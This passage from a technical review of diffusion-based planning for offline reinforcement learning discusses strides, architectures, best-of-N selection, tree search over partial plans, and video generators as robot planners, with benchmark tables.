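| DV | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Stride of 1 | 142.4 | 57.8 | 77.5 |
| Stride of 1, actions generated with states | 151.1 | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| U-Net instead of Transformer | 155.2 | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Classifier guidance instead of selection | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance instead of selection | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 |
| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |

The last three rows show each method at its best stride. The U-Net row uses strides of 15 in the mazes and 4 in Kitchen.

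### Actions and strides

At a stride of 1, inferring actions with an inverse dynamics model beat generating them together with the states on AntMaze and Kitchen, but lost on Maze2D. Lu and colleagues suggest that joint generation becomes harder as actions gain dimensions, and Maze2D actions have only two. If so, Adroit should favour inverse dynamics most, because its hand and arm have about 30 actuated joints. But inverse dynamics averaged 69.5 on Adroit and joint generation 67.9, and joint generation won by 15.2 to 1.5 on one of the door datasets. So the number of action dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

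Longer strides usually helped. They let a plan with the same number of states reach further ahead, which matters when the reward comes only at the end of a long route. On Kitchen, the score rose from 77.5 at a stride of 1 to 81.3 at 2 and 83.8 at 4. On AntMaze, it fell from 57.8 at a stride of 1 to 29.6 at 5, then rose to 79.4 at 15 and 83.2 at 25, so testing only a stride of 5 would have wrongly suggested that longer strides hurt. On Adroit, a stride of 2 beat a stride of 1 by only 0.7 points.

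A long stride makes the inverse dynamics model's task less well defined, because many action sequences connect two states 25 steps apart. DV still works, probably because it needs only the first of those actions and replans after executing it.

### Transformer, U-Net and depth

Lu and colleagues recommend a Transformer, in which every planned state can influence every other directly, over the U-Net that Diffuser and most of its successors use. Most of the evidence comes from Kitchen, where the Transformer scored 83.8 and the U-Net 24.6. The two scored similarly in the mazes, and the U-Net was slightly ahead on AntMaze at a stride of 15 (81.1 to 79.4).

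The Kitchen result may reflect training as much as architecture, since Diffuser scored 54.1 there with a U-Net. The same may be true on Adroit. U-Nets with 4 million and 16 million parameters scored about zero there, even on expert data, while one with 63 million scored 67.8, close to the 69.5 of a Transformer with 2.6 million. Lu and colleagues conclude that the U-Net needs about 25 times as many parameters as the Transformer. But their rerun of Diffuser averaged 58.9 on the same tasks, so the scores near zero look more like failed training than a limit of U-Nets.

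The Transformer's advantage may come from attending directly to distant planned states. On Kitchen, it attended strongly to states about 25 time steps away, whether the stride was 1 or 4. A U-Net's local convolutions connect states that far apart only indirectly.

On Adroit, a second Transformer layer raised the score from 23.3 to 69.5, but a third did not raise it further (68.1). A single layer was enough only in the smallest maze.

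### Selecting plans instead of steering them

In selection, the critic scores only finished plans, which avoids the errors of guiding partly denoised ones. Selection also has no guidance scale to tune. Lu and colleagues tuned the scale separately for each task in the guided versions, and for classifier-free guidance they tuned the requested return as well. Selection still had the highest average score across Maze2D, AntMaze and Adroit, at 69.5, against 67.7 for classifier-free guidance, 62.0 for classifier guidance and 60.9 for one unguided plan.

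Classifier-free guidance did worse than a single unguided plan on AntMaze. Lu and colleagues point out that it conditions on a fixed target return, but the return still available changes during an episode. A target that suits the start may be impossible to reach later.

The effect of having the critic choose the best of 50 plans also depended on the stride. On AntMaze, compared with using a single unguided plan, it lowered the score from 59.6 to 57.8 at a stride of 1 and from 41.4 to 29.6 at a stride of 5, perhaps because a short plan covers too little of the route for the critic to judge it. At a stride of 15, it raised the score from 35.1 to 79.4.

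Kitchen was the exception, with classifier-free guidance scoring 88.6 and selection 83.8. Lu and colleagues propose that selection works best when the recordings contain many near-optimal trajectories. A substantial share of the data from the two mazes is near-optimal, but most Kitchen data are not. Arithmetic supports this explanation, since a batch of 50 unguided plans has a 92% chance of containing at least one good plan if 5% of plans are good, but only a 5% chance if 0.1% are. Guidance can move the samples towards these rare good plans.

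Three groups of tasks with one exception are weak evidence for a general rule, but other results point the same way. Selection averaged 115.4 on Adroit's four expert datasets, against 111.7 for classifier-free guidance. On the four datasets that mix demonstrations with imitations of them, both averaged about 24. For locomotion, where many recordings show mediocre behaviour, DV's default settings also weight the training data towards better behaviour, so its results there do not come from selection alone.

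Later papers differ on whether to guide sampling or to select from many sampled plans. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that recent high-performing planners have adopted selection, but proposes learning a distribution of starting noise that the denoiser turns into high-value plans. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), which generates single actions, argues for classifier-free guidance because sampling and filtering many candidates takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by selecting among guided plans for their walking robot, but Lu and colleagues compared them only as alternatives.

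### N as a second dial

Selection also has a strength setting, the number of candidates N. At N = 1 the planner samples from the prior, and increasing N shifts its choices towards higher-scoring plans.

To see how far it moves, rank every plan the prior can produce by its critic score, and let u be a plan's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the prior is the average logarithm of that density:

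ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses E[ln u] = −1/N. For N = 50, the result is 3.91 − 0.98 ≈ 2.9 nats.

Many papers on best-of-N selection in language models treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when each outcome is so rare that the N samples almost never repeat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, which include a diffusion model's plans.

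The earlier example of a robot that walks, jogs or sprints shows the effect of N. The last column again covers the case where the planned sprints fail and earn 0.

| N | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Actual KL (nats) | Estimated return | True return if sprints fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
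| 500 | 5.22 | 4.55 | 2.99 | 0.01 |

In best-of-N selection, N is easier to interpret than a guidance scale. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward changes nothing. The user also knows the upper limit on the divergence from the prior before sampling, and no plan can become more than N times as likely as it was under the prior. However, selection gives a slightly worse tradeoff between return and resemblance to the prior. Exact tilting would reach the same estimated return as best-of-50 with a divergence of 2.27 nats instead of 2.56.

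The table also shows that N can be too large. With failing sprints, the true return peaks near N = 17 and almost vanishes by N = 500, because a large batch nearly always contains the plan that the critic overrates. Raising N strengthens selection more slowly than raising a guidance scale. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats, so a plan that the prior produces once in a million draws remains impractical to sample. In very large mazes, random samples may contain no useful route.

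### Planners against policies

A diffusion policy uses the same kind of generative model but produces only the next action or few actions, without planning future states. Instead, a critic estimates the long-term return of each action. Diffusion-QL, the best-known example, adds this estimate to the training loss so that the policy learns to favour high-value actions.

Lu and colleagues found that planners did better on the maze and kitchen tasks, while Diffusion-QL beat every planner on locomotion. They reason that locomotion needs little lookahead and gives a reward at every step, whereas the maze and kitchen tasks give rewards only for reaching distant goals, which makes a critic hard to train.

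Later results weaken the case for planners in mazes. In *DPDP*, An and Zhou (2026) rebuilt DV and Diffusion-QL with matching noise schedules. The table adds their results for both, and for two versions of their own method, DPDP.

| System | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Diffusion-QL, original figures | – | 64.6 | 61.6 | 87.9 |
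| Diffusion-QL, independent replication | 159.8 | 80.5 | 60.3 | 89.1 |
| DV, rebuilt by An and Zhou | 159.5 | 81.2 | – | 83.4 |
| Diffusion-QL, rebuilt by An and Zhou | 158.2 | 81.4 | – | 88.8 |
| DPDP, combined during sampling | 168.9 | 82.4 | – | 84.5 |
| DPDP, fine-tuned | 167.4 | 85.7 | – | 84.3 |

The planner leads by almost 19 points in the original AntMaze figures but ties in the rebuilt versions. Planning still has a large advantage only on Kitchen, which has just two datasets.

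### Joining a planner and a policy

DPDP rests on the observation that an inverse dynamics model has preferences of its own. Given the current state s and the next planned state g, the model picks action a with probability

p(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) · p_B(a | s)

P(g | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to g, and p_B is how often a appears in s in the recordings. If several actions would reach g, the model picks the one most common in the recordings, not the most valuable. An and Zhou replace p_B with p_Q, the distribution of actions from Diffusion-QL.

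Suppose action A is twice as likely as action B to reach the planned state, and the recordings chose A 90% of the time. The ordinary model then picks A about 95% of the time. If Diffusion-QL chooses B 70% of the time, DPDP picks A 46% of the time.

One version of DPDP needs no further training. At each noise level, it adds the difference between the noise predictions for p_Q and p_B to the inverse dynamics model's prediction. Adding scores does not give the exact product distribution, a problem that also arises when a planner combines objectives, so An and Zhou apply a Langevin correction after each denoising step. The other version fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model on pairs of actions, treating the action from Diffusion-QL as preferred to the one from recorded behaviour.

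Both versions improved on the rebuilt DV in all three groups of tasks. The fine-tuned version gained 4.5 points on AntMaze, mostly from one dataset that rose from 79.5 to 92.8. The other three AntMaze datasets gained 1.6 points on average. On locomotion, both versions gained about one point and still scored below Diffusion-QL. The training-free version beat the rebuilt DV's 81.2 on AntMaze only with one correction per step. It scored 79.2 with none, 73.0 with three and 76.7 with five. More corrections should in theory bring the samples closer to the target, but imperfect networks or too large a correction step could explain why the scores dropped.

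A simpler way to use the critic is to sample several actions from the inverse dynamics model and execute the one with the highest estimated value. With 16 candidates, this method's average score on Maze2D was 163.0, between those of the rebuilt DV and DPDP. An and Zhou warn that a larger search can amplify the critic's overestimates.

### Tuning and borrowed scores

Lu and colleagues took most baseline scores in their main comparison from earlier papers. *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (Puthumanaillam and Ornik, 2026) lists Diffuser at 31.9 on AntMaze-Medium, while Lu and colleagues list it at 2.0 and 6.7 on the two datasets for that maze. DV beats Diffuser by a wide margin by either paper's scores, but smaller gaps between systems could come from differences in setup.

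Tuning can also change a ranking. On Adroit, changing only the learning rate raised Diffusion-QL from 44.8 to 62.3. Decision Diffuser reached 71.2, slightly above DV's 69.5, after Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of target return and guidance scale for each task. DV was not tuned for each task, which is an advantage in offline use. However, its general design came from several rounds of search scored in the simulator, and Fu and colleagues warn that this practice gives an overoptimistic picture.

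The standard errors also understate the uncertainty in the results, because they measure variation over 500 test episodes, not between training runs. All the tasks are simulated, and the planner receives exact positions and velocities instead of camera images. Lu and colleagues list vision, partial observation and larger models among the things they did not test.

### Planning speed

Best-of-N selection multiplies the computation by N, though a graphics processor can denoise many plans in parallel. Puthumanaillam and Ornik measured Diffuser's planning time at 149 milliseconds with one candidate and 280 with 64. The 20 denoising steps cause most of the delay because they must run one after another.

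Their own method trains a network to produce a whole plan in one step, which cut the time for 64 candidates to about 5 milliseconds. On a small drone, it replanned 38 times a second, compared with 4 for Diffuser, and reached the goal in 94% of trials, against 92%. On a robot arm, its success rate was 90%, against 88%. These differences in success are too small to show that faster replanning improved the robots' behaviour. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also speeds up sampling, and it keeps a Transformer, strides, inverse dynamics and selection by a critic.

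A more radical way to save time is to skip planning during execution. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind DV, trained a small network called Habi to reproduce the planner's chosen actions from the current state alone. On a laptop processor, Diffuser made 0.03 to 0.23 decisions per second, DV 0.7 to 7.5, and Habi 386 to 1,533. Habi scored within three points of DV on Maze2D, AntMaze and Kitchen, and outscored it on locomotion, 89.2 to 83.5.

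Habi still selects among samples, drawing five candidate actions and executing the one its critic scores highest. Without that step, its AntMaze average fell from 80.3 to 65.4, almost entirely because its score on one dataset fell from 65.2 to 3.8. Using fifty or more candidates improved results little further and sometimes made them slightly worse.

Habi learns actions for one objective, so a new goal or constraint requires running the planner again and retraining the network. Diffuser can apply the change at the next decision.

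## Does explicit search over plans help, and does it scale with compute?

Explicit search helps most where a planner almost never samples a whole plan that works. On the largest mazes, it raised success from near zero to near 100%, and its results improved with more computing time. In most of these tests, however, the planner judged its plans with a nearly correct score. There is much less evidence on search that relies on a learned critic.

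### Why more sampling is not enough

A planner can use extra computing time to run more denoising steps or draw more samples. More denoising steps make the sampler follow the model's distribution more accurately but don't change the distribution, so the gains soon level off. Drawing more plans helps only if some of them are good, and the planner doesn't use one sample to improve the next.

Suppose a route has five segments and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. A whole plan is then right about once in 3,125 samples. A planner that could check each segment before moving on would need to sample about 25 segments, which takes as much denoising as five whole plans. But a segment that looks good can lead to a dead end, so the planner must judge it by what follows and be able to backtrack.

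### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, does this by building a tree of partial plans. It repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, each time choosing the child with the highest value of v + W · √(ln N / n).
2. **Expansion.** Add a new child, which extends the partial plan.
3. **Simulation.** Complete the plan quickly and score it.
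4. **Backpropagation.** Update the average score of every node on the path back to the root.

Here v is the child's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The constant W sets how strongly the search favours children it has rarely visited. Suppose one child has an average of 0.6 after 20 visits and another has 0.5 after 4. With W = √2, their values are 1.16 and 1.76, so the search visits the second child next. As visits accumulate, the average score matters more.

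### Searching over partly denoised plans

*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* applies these search steps to a diffusion planner called MCTD. It cuts the plan into segments and makes each segment a node, so a 500-step plan cut into five segments gives a tree 5 levels deep instead of 500. MCTD builds on Diffusion Forcing, which lets it denoise early segments first and then generate later ones that follow from them.

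Each branch of the search uses a guidance level from a short list, such as 0 (no guidance), 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, because a robot's actions are continuous and can't all be listed as branches.

In the simulation step, MCTD denoises the remaining segments quickly by skipping ahead ten noise levels at a time. A hand-written function then scores the finished plan. It penalizes physically impossible jumps in position and gives (H − t)/H for reaching the goal at step t of H, so arriving at step 300 of 500 scores 0.4. The search can stop as soon as it finds a plan that reaches the goal.

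The table gives success rates in percent on OGBench mazes, using training data that contain long trips. Each figure covers 50 runs.

| Maze | Diffuser | Diffuser, random search | Diffuser, goal fixed | Diffusion Forcing | MCTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 58 | 60 | 84 | 65 | 100 |
| Point, large | 44 | 34 | 94 | 74 | 98 |
| Point, giant | 0 | 4 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Ant, medium | 36 | 48 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
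| Ant, large | 14 | 20 | 86 | 57 | 98 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 94 |

Random search draws many plans and keeps the one with the highest score. It used about as many denoising steps as MCTD but scored 4% on the giant point maze, where MCTD scored 100%.

That comparison overstates the benefit of search. Random search sampled from Diffuser's weaker network with guidance scales of 0.01 to 0.3, whereas MCTD chose from scales of 0.5 to 4 on that maze. The methods in the first two columns also steer plans by their distance to the goal. When the goal was fixed in the plan instead, Diffuser nearly matched MCTD on the large point maze without search, and the gap remained wide only on the giant mazes. For the ant robot, the paper reports the best of three attempts per run, which raises the scores of all methods.

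An ablation on the giant point maze gives cleaner evidence because it removes one component at a time. Success was 8% with neither tree search nor early-first denoising, 18% with search alone, 34% with early-first denoising alone, and 100% with both. This fits the aim of early-first denoising, to settle a segment before the search builds on it.

Backtracking also mattered. A greedy version that kept the best child at each branching point and never went back scored 0% on the giant maze, even with 20 children per branch.

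Search helped much less when a robot arm had to move several cubes. MCTD succeeded 98% of the time with one cube, 22% with two and 0% with three or four. Its plans often tried to move several cubes at once. Replanning during the task raised success with two cubes to 50%, but success with four stayed at 0%. Much of the remaining failure came from the learned policy that carried out the plan. With a policy trained only on single-cube data, success was 78% with two cubes, 40% with three and 24% with four.

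### The guidance scale as a search action

MCTD selects a guidance level for each branch, so the paper also compared five sets of levels on the point mazes to test how carefully a user needs to tune the guidance scale. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Guidance levels | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 | 88 | 44 | 54 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
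| 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 98 | 80 | 74 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sets containing only weak or only strong levels did worse in the larger mazes, while the set that included the extreme values 10 and 100 did at least as well as any other. The search presumably scored the plans produced at those extremes and then favoured other branches. MCTD users therefore need a range that includes a useful level, which is much easier to provide than a single well-tuned value.

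This makes planning less sensitive to the choice of guidance scale but doesn't calibrate the scale. Every set contained more than one level, so the results can't separate the benefit of mixing levels within a plan from the benefit of having one good level available. The search can reject overguided plans only if the score distinguishes them from better plans.

### What extra computing time buys

MCTD's success rate on the giant point maze rose towards 100% as the limit on denoising steps increased. Diffuser gained little from more denoising steps or more random samples. But MCTD took 264 seconds to plan for that maze, compared with 46 for Diffusion Forcing and 6 for Diffuser.

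Extra time helped only if the search used it well:

- **Exploration.** With W = 0, the search favoured whichever branch had the best average and reached 82% on the giant maze in 25 seconds. The default W = √2 reached 100% in 215 seconds.
- **Simulation.** Without skipping any noise levels, planning took 632 seconds. Skipping 20 at a time cut this to 185 seconds and kept success at 100%. Completing plans in one step cut success to 10%, because the scores became too inaccurate to guide the search.
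- **Segments.** On the large maze, success was 80% with one segment, 100% with five and 92% with twenty. With twenty segments, the search always used up its limit of 500 rounds.

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* that expansion and simulation, the two steps that require denoising, take more than 99% of MCTD's time. Their faster version, Fast-MCTD, explores many branches in parallel and updates the tree after each batch. To keep the whole batch from choosing the same node, selection also counts visits still in progress. Without this count, planning for the giant point maze took 221 seconds instead of about 13. Fast-MCTD also plans with a longer stride, which makes the tree shallower.

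These changes cut planning time on the giant point maze from 264 to 2.4 seconds and kept success at 100%. For the ant, the time fell from 215 to 2.5 seconds and success from 94% to 90%. Success fell more on the large mazes, from 98% to 80% for the point robot and from 98% to 77% for the ant. Parallel search alone scored 100% for the point robot and 90% for the ant on those mazes, so most of the loss came from the coarser plans. Yoon and colleagues attribute this loss to too few starting positions in the coarser training data. Running more than about 200 branches in parallel also lowered success, because the search then chose branches using outdated scores.

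### Refining and joining whole plans

*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* searches by improving complete plans. It first samples parent plans, using a repulsive force to push them apart. For each parent, it picks a random time step, keeps the part of the plan before that step, adds some noise to the rest and denoises again with reward guidance to produce a child plan. It then executes the highest-scoring plan among the parents and children.

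The paper tested this on a block-placing task with two attractive locations. The worse location had a broad reward peak, which is easy to find, and the better one had a narrow peak. The planner scored 66.8, compared with 35.7 for best-of-N selection, which draws whole plans and keeps the best. Nearly all of the gain came from refinement through child plans. The planner scored 35.5 without them and 66.6 without the repulsive force. More samples didn't close the gap. Going from 6 to 24 samples raised the planner's score from 65.1 to 70.0 and best-of-N's from 34.8 to 37.2.

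Search can also join plans into routes longer than any in the training data. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (Yoon, Cho and Ahn, 2025) trained MCTD only on short trips, and it scored 0% on the giant mazes even with replanning. The paper's method searches over sequences of whole plans joined end to end. When it searched from scratch, it still scored 0% on the giant point maze because the number of combinations grows exponentially. When it built a graph of routes between waypoints in advance, it scored 100% and took 37 seconds per task. Building the graph takes a lot of computation, so this approach suits a maze the robot will use many times.

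*ChronoForest* (Seo and Park, 2026) grows several trees at once, from the start, the goal and any places the robot must visit. A learned temporal distance, which estimates how many steps separate two states, guides segment sampling and ranks the nodes. The planner samples several segments from each promising node, discards poor ones and keeps one from each group of similar segments. It joins two trees when their paths come close enough in space.

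ChronoForest, trained on short trips, succeeded 99.5% of the time on the giant ant maze, compared with 84% for the best earlier diffusion planner in its comparison. When it sampled one segment per node, it succeeded only 18% of the time. The 18% is the more reliable baseline because it comes from Seo and Park's own system, while they took the rival scores from earlier papers.

### Why simple selection did well elsewhere

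Best-of-N selection probably did well in Lu and colleagues' D4RL mazes because good plans were common there and replanning after every action could correct a mediocre one. On the giant OGBench mazes, random search chose one plan and followed it for the whole episode, and few of its samples reached the goal. The block-placing experiments fit the same pattern, with tree search and selection scoring about the same on an ordinary stacking task (61.2 and 59.9).

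Search also applies more optimization pressure for the same amount of denoising. Choosing the best of five samples moves a plan at most 0.81 nats from the prior. If a planner instead chooses the best of five options for each of five segments, the limit rises to 4.0 nats. Ignoring simulation, this takes as much denoising as generating five whole plans, whereas selecting among whole plans would need about 155 samples to reach the same limit. This makes search efficient at finding both rare good plans and plans that a faulty critic overrates.

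### Searching with a learned critic

In the maze tests, MCTD scores plans using the true goal position rather than a learned estimate of return. This score doesn't check for walls, so the planner relies on the prior to avoid them. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* also chooses plans with the task's own objective. Good results in these tests show that search can find high-scoring plans, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the score is wrong.

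In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of score, searching over denoising steps instead of plan segments. One version denoises many samples in parallel and, at each noise level, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Another denoises a single sample and, if its estimated score falls too low, adds noise back and denoises it again.

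On giant and even larger point mazes, Zhang and colleagues scored plans by how far they cut into walls, which requires a map. Success exceeded 90%, and both versions of their search needed less computation than best-of-N selection. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, they used a learned critic to choose single actions. Search averaged 86.1 without further training, close to the 86.6 that contrastive guidance reached with the same diffusion model and critic. They did not report how the locomotion scores changed with more computation.

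In a smaller test, An and Zhou used a learned critic to choose among 4 or 16 candidate actions. This changed locomotion scores by less than a point compared with taking a single sample, and it did not give the best result on any task.

ChronoForest provides the best evidence that search can succeed with an imperfect learned score. Seo and Park selected problems in which the learned distance gave the wrong order for visiting three places. Routes that followed that order averaged 181.8 in length. When the planner revised the order as its trees grew, the average fell to 172.2, close to the 170.2 it achieved with the correct order from the maze map. The search could correct the learned distance because it also tested whether paths met. Seo and Park warn that a badly calibrated distance can still waste the search on poor connections.

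*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports success with learned value functions that researchers had considered too unreliable for search. It adds a soft penalty to make them usable and searches a graph to guide an existing policy. It does not use a diffusion model.

Using separate models to guide and to judge samples can make it less likely that the samples exploit a model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on images, using one classifier to steer samples, another to select among them, and a third to measure how many showed the requested class. With eight samples, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 35.8% when a single classifier both steered and selected. A planner could use two critics in the same way, although critics trained on the same recordings may share errors.

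## Can a video generator serve as a planner?

Video generators can already plan short, simple manipulation tasks, but they often produce motions that a robot can't carry out. The approach extends trajectory diffusion from arrays of numbers to video. Given the current camera image and a written instruction, a video diffusion model generates a short clip of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then turns the frames into actions for the robot to execute. The main attraction is that the video model can learn from ordinary video, which is abundant, while robot recordings with action labels are scarce.

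### UniPi

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design in a system called UniPi. One video model generates a few widely spaced frames, and a second fills in the frames between them. A small network then infers the robot's actions. To save computation, the robot executes them without replanning.

Du and colleagues at first fixed the first frame by overwriting it during sampling, as Diffuser does with the current state, but the later frames drifted from the observed scene. They then trained the model to take the first frame as an input, which raised success on a block-placing task from 13.2% to 52.4%. Success rose to 59.1% when they also supplied that frame as context for every later frame and generated the video from coarse to fine.

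In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a white block, colour it by placing it in a bowl, and put it in a stated position relative to another block. UniPi completed 60.1% of placing tasks and 46.1% of relation tasks on instructions it had not seen in training, compared with 13.2% and 9.6% for the best baselines. One baseline is named after Diffuser but generates only actions from a camera image, so the result supports generating frames over generating actions but does not test Diffuser's full planner.

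Du and colleagues also pretrained UniPi on 14 million captioned videos and a larger set of images, then fine-tuned it on about 5,800 videos of real robots. They report 77.1% success, compared with 72.6% without the pretraining. A classifier judged success from the last generated frame, and no robot executed the plans, so the results show that most videos ended in the right state but not that a robot could have reached it.

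### VERA

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents VERA, which keeps UniPi's two parts and replans as the robot moves. Its planner is a video model with 14 billion parameters, pretrained on general video and then fine-tuned on robot video without action labels. For the real robot arm, the fine-tuning data were 39,816 recordings. VERA repeats four steps:

1. Encode the recent camera images and the instruction.
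2. Generate the next 16 frames in 40 denoising steps.
3. Infer actions from the first four frames and discard the rest.
4. Execute those actions, add the new camera images to the history, and plan again.

The inverse dynamics model doesn't predict actions directly. For each pixel p, it estimates a matrix J(p) that converts a small change in action, δa, into the motion of that pixel. A separate program measures the motion v(p) between two generated frames, and the controller chooses the action that minimizes

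Σ ‖J(p) · δa − v(p)‖² + λ‖δa‖²

Suppose that turning one joint by a degree moves one pixel by 4 units and another by 2, and that these pixels move by 8 and 5 units in the video. If λ is negligible, the best estimate of the joint's rotation is (4 × 8 + 2 × 5) / (4² + 2²) = 2.1 degrees. The network can learn J from undirected movement, so it needs no demonstrations of the task.

The table gives success rates in simulation. Both systems use the same video planner, and the baseline predicts actions directly from pairs of frames, as UniPi does.

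| Task | Direct prediction | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 74.4% | 92.5% |
| Manipulating objects with a robot arm | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Turning a cube in a 16-joint hand | 0.0% | 70.0% |

The zeros show how much depends on the translation from video to action, but they are also a weak baseline. A third design, which predicts actions directly from an image and the measured pixel motion, reconstructed the arm's actions more accurately than VERA (an error of 0.09 against 0.19), but the paper doesn't report its success rate.

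VERA followed simple instructions on a real robot arm successfully 60% of the time. DreamZero, which generates video and actions together, reached 90%, and π0.5, which maps images and text straight to actions, reached 30%. When VERA failed, its generated videos still showed the task completed, but the inferred actions didn't reproduce them. VERA did much better than the other two on prompts that required reasoning, such as pushing the button that matches a wrench's colour, where they often acted on the wrong object. VERA also turned a cube in a real robotic hand, though the paper gives no success rate for this.

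### World action models

UniPi, VERA and DreamZero are world action models. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines these as policies that couple action generation with the prediction of future observations. A world model, by contrast, predicts what an action will do and needs a separate planner or controller to choose one. The tutorial distinguishes four designs of world action model.

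| Design | How it uses video prediction | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine, then execute | Generates frames, then infers actions from them | Each part can learn from different data, and people can inspect the plan | Errors in the frames carry over to the actions |
| Video features | Feeds the video model's internal features to an action network | Avoids generating a full video | The plan is hard to inspect |
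| Joint generation | Generates frames and actions in one model | Trains actions together with the future they should produce | Needs scarce action-labelled data |
| Auxiliary prediction | Predicts video in training and can drop it afterwards | Fast when the robot acts | No explicit plan guides the robot |

UniPi and VERA use the first design, and DreamZero uses the third. The last design fits the definition only loosely, because the robot may act without predicting anything.

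Models that generate video and actions jointly seem to benefit from predicting the video. *VideoVLA* (2025) reports that one such model's success fell substantially on every task when it predicted only actions. Another variant replaces the inverse dynamics model with a policy trained to imitate what a video shows. In one demonstration in *Entangle* (2026), a robot followed a generated video by pushing a pen holder forward and then gathering three pens, but a single demonstration is little evidence of reliability.

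### Where the objective sits

In video planners, the goal usually enters not as the gradient of a return but as text or as an image of the desired result. UniPi applies classifier-free guidance, with one scale that strengthens both the instruction and the first frame. Bayes' rule shows what the text contributes:

p(video | text) ∝ p(video) · p(text | video)

The second factor has the same role as h(τ) in Diffuser. It measures how well the instruction describes the video, not how quickly, efficiently or safely the robot acts. A video in which a cup floats onto a shelf may fit the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" as well as one where a gripper carries it. Only the prior, p(video), makes the floating cup unlikely. Raising the guidance scale gives the instruction more weight relative to the prior, so in principle it could make such videos more common.

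The objective therefore comes partly from the prompt and partly from the training videos. A user who wants a gentle movement has to ask for it in words, which works only if the model has learned what those words look like in video. Adding a reward gradient is possible but rare. In one example, Du and colleagues guided UniPi towards an intermediate image so that the robot would move a particular block, but they give no success rate.

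### Films that a robot cannot follow

Video models can also break physics in less obvious ways. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the opening image and instructions for 101 simulated manipulation tasks. For the general video generators, they tracked the gripper through each video, estimated its 3D path and executed that path in a simulator. The best model, SeedDance 2.0, succeeded on 16.5% of tasks. Only Kling 3.0 completed any multi-stage tasks, succeeding on 6.2% of them.

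Some of these failures came from converting video into robot movement. When Zhao and colleagues applied the conversion to videos of successful executions, the success rate was 60.4%. It rose to 98.1% when they replaced the estimated depth with the simulator's exact values. But the generated videos also had clear faults, with objects floating, grippers appearing to move things without properly grasping them, and the robot's motion breaking down. Fine-tuning one model on robot videos made its output look more like robot footage, but the success rate stayed between 4% and 5%.

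Zhao and colleagues conclude that visual quality is a poor predictor of success. When AI models scored the videos for physical plausibility, the correlation between those scores and success was −0.03. The study's human ratings support a narrower conclusion, because people could apparently tell the better planners from the worse ones even though the AI judges could not. Across the 11 model versions tested, the average human rating of how well execution would go had a correlation of about 0.88 with actual success, and human ratings of physical plausibility had a correlation of about 0.64.

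### Correcting a film with a world model

One remedy treats the film as a rough suggestion. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, propose GVP-WM, which starts with a film generated between an image of the current state and an image of the goal. A learned world model supplies a function f that predicts the next state from recent states and actions, where each state z is a compact code for an image. GVP-WM then searches for states and actions that minimize

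λᵥ · (distance from the film) + λ_g · (distance of the last state from the goal) + λᵣ · (size of the actions)

subject to each state following from the earlier ones under f. The search starts from the film's own states. At first it can violate the dynamics cheaply, but the penalty for doing so grows each round, so the plan gradually moves from what the film shows to what the world model allows. The robot executes the first action and plans again.

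Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM on Push-T, a block-pushing task, and Wall, where an agent must get around a barrier. They used the video model either as released or after fine-tuning it on 100 demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent for different numbers of time steps.

| Method | Push-T, 25 | Push-T, 50 | Push-T, 80 | Wall, 25 | Wall, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, no film | 74 | 28 | 6 | 92 | 74 |
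| UniPi, fine-tuned video model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 18 |
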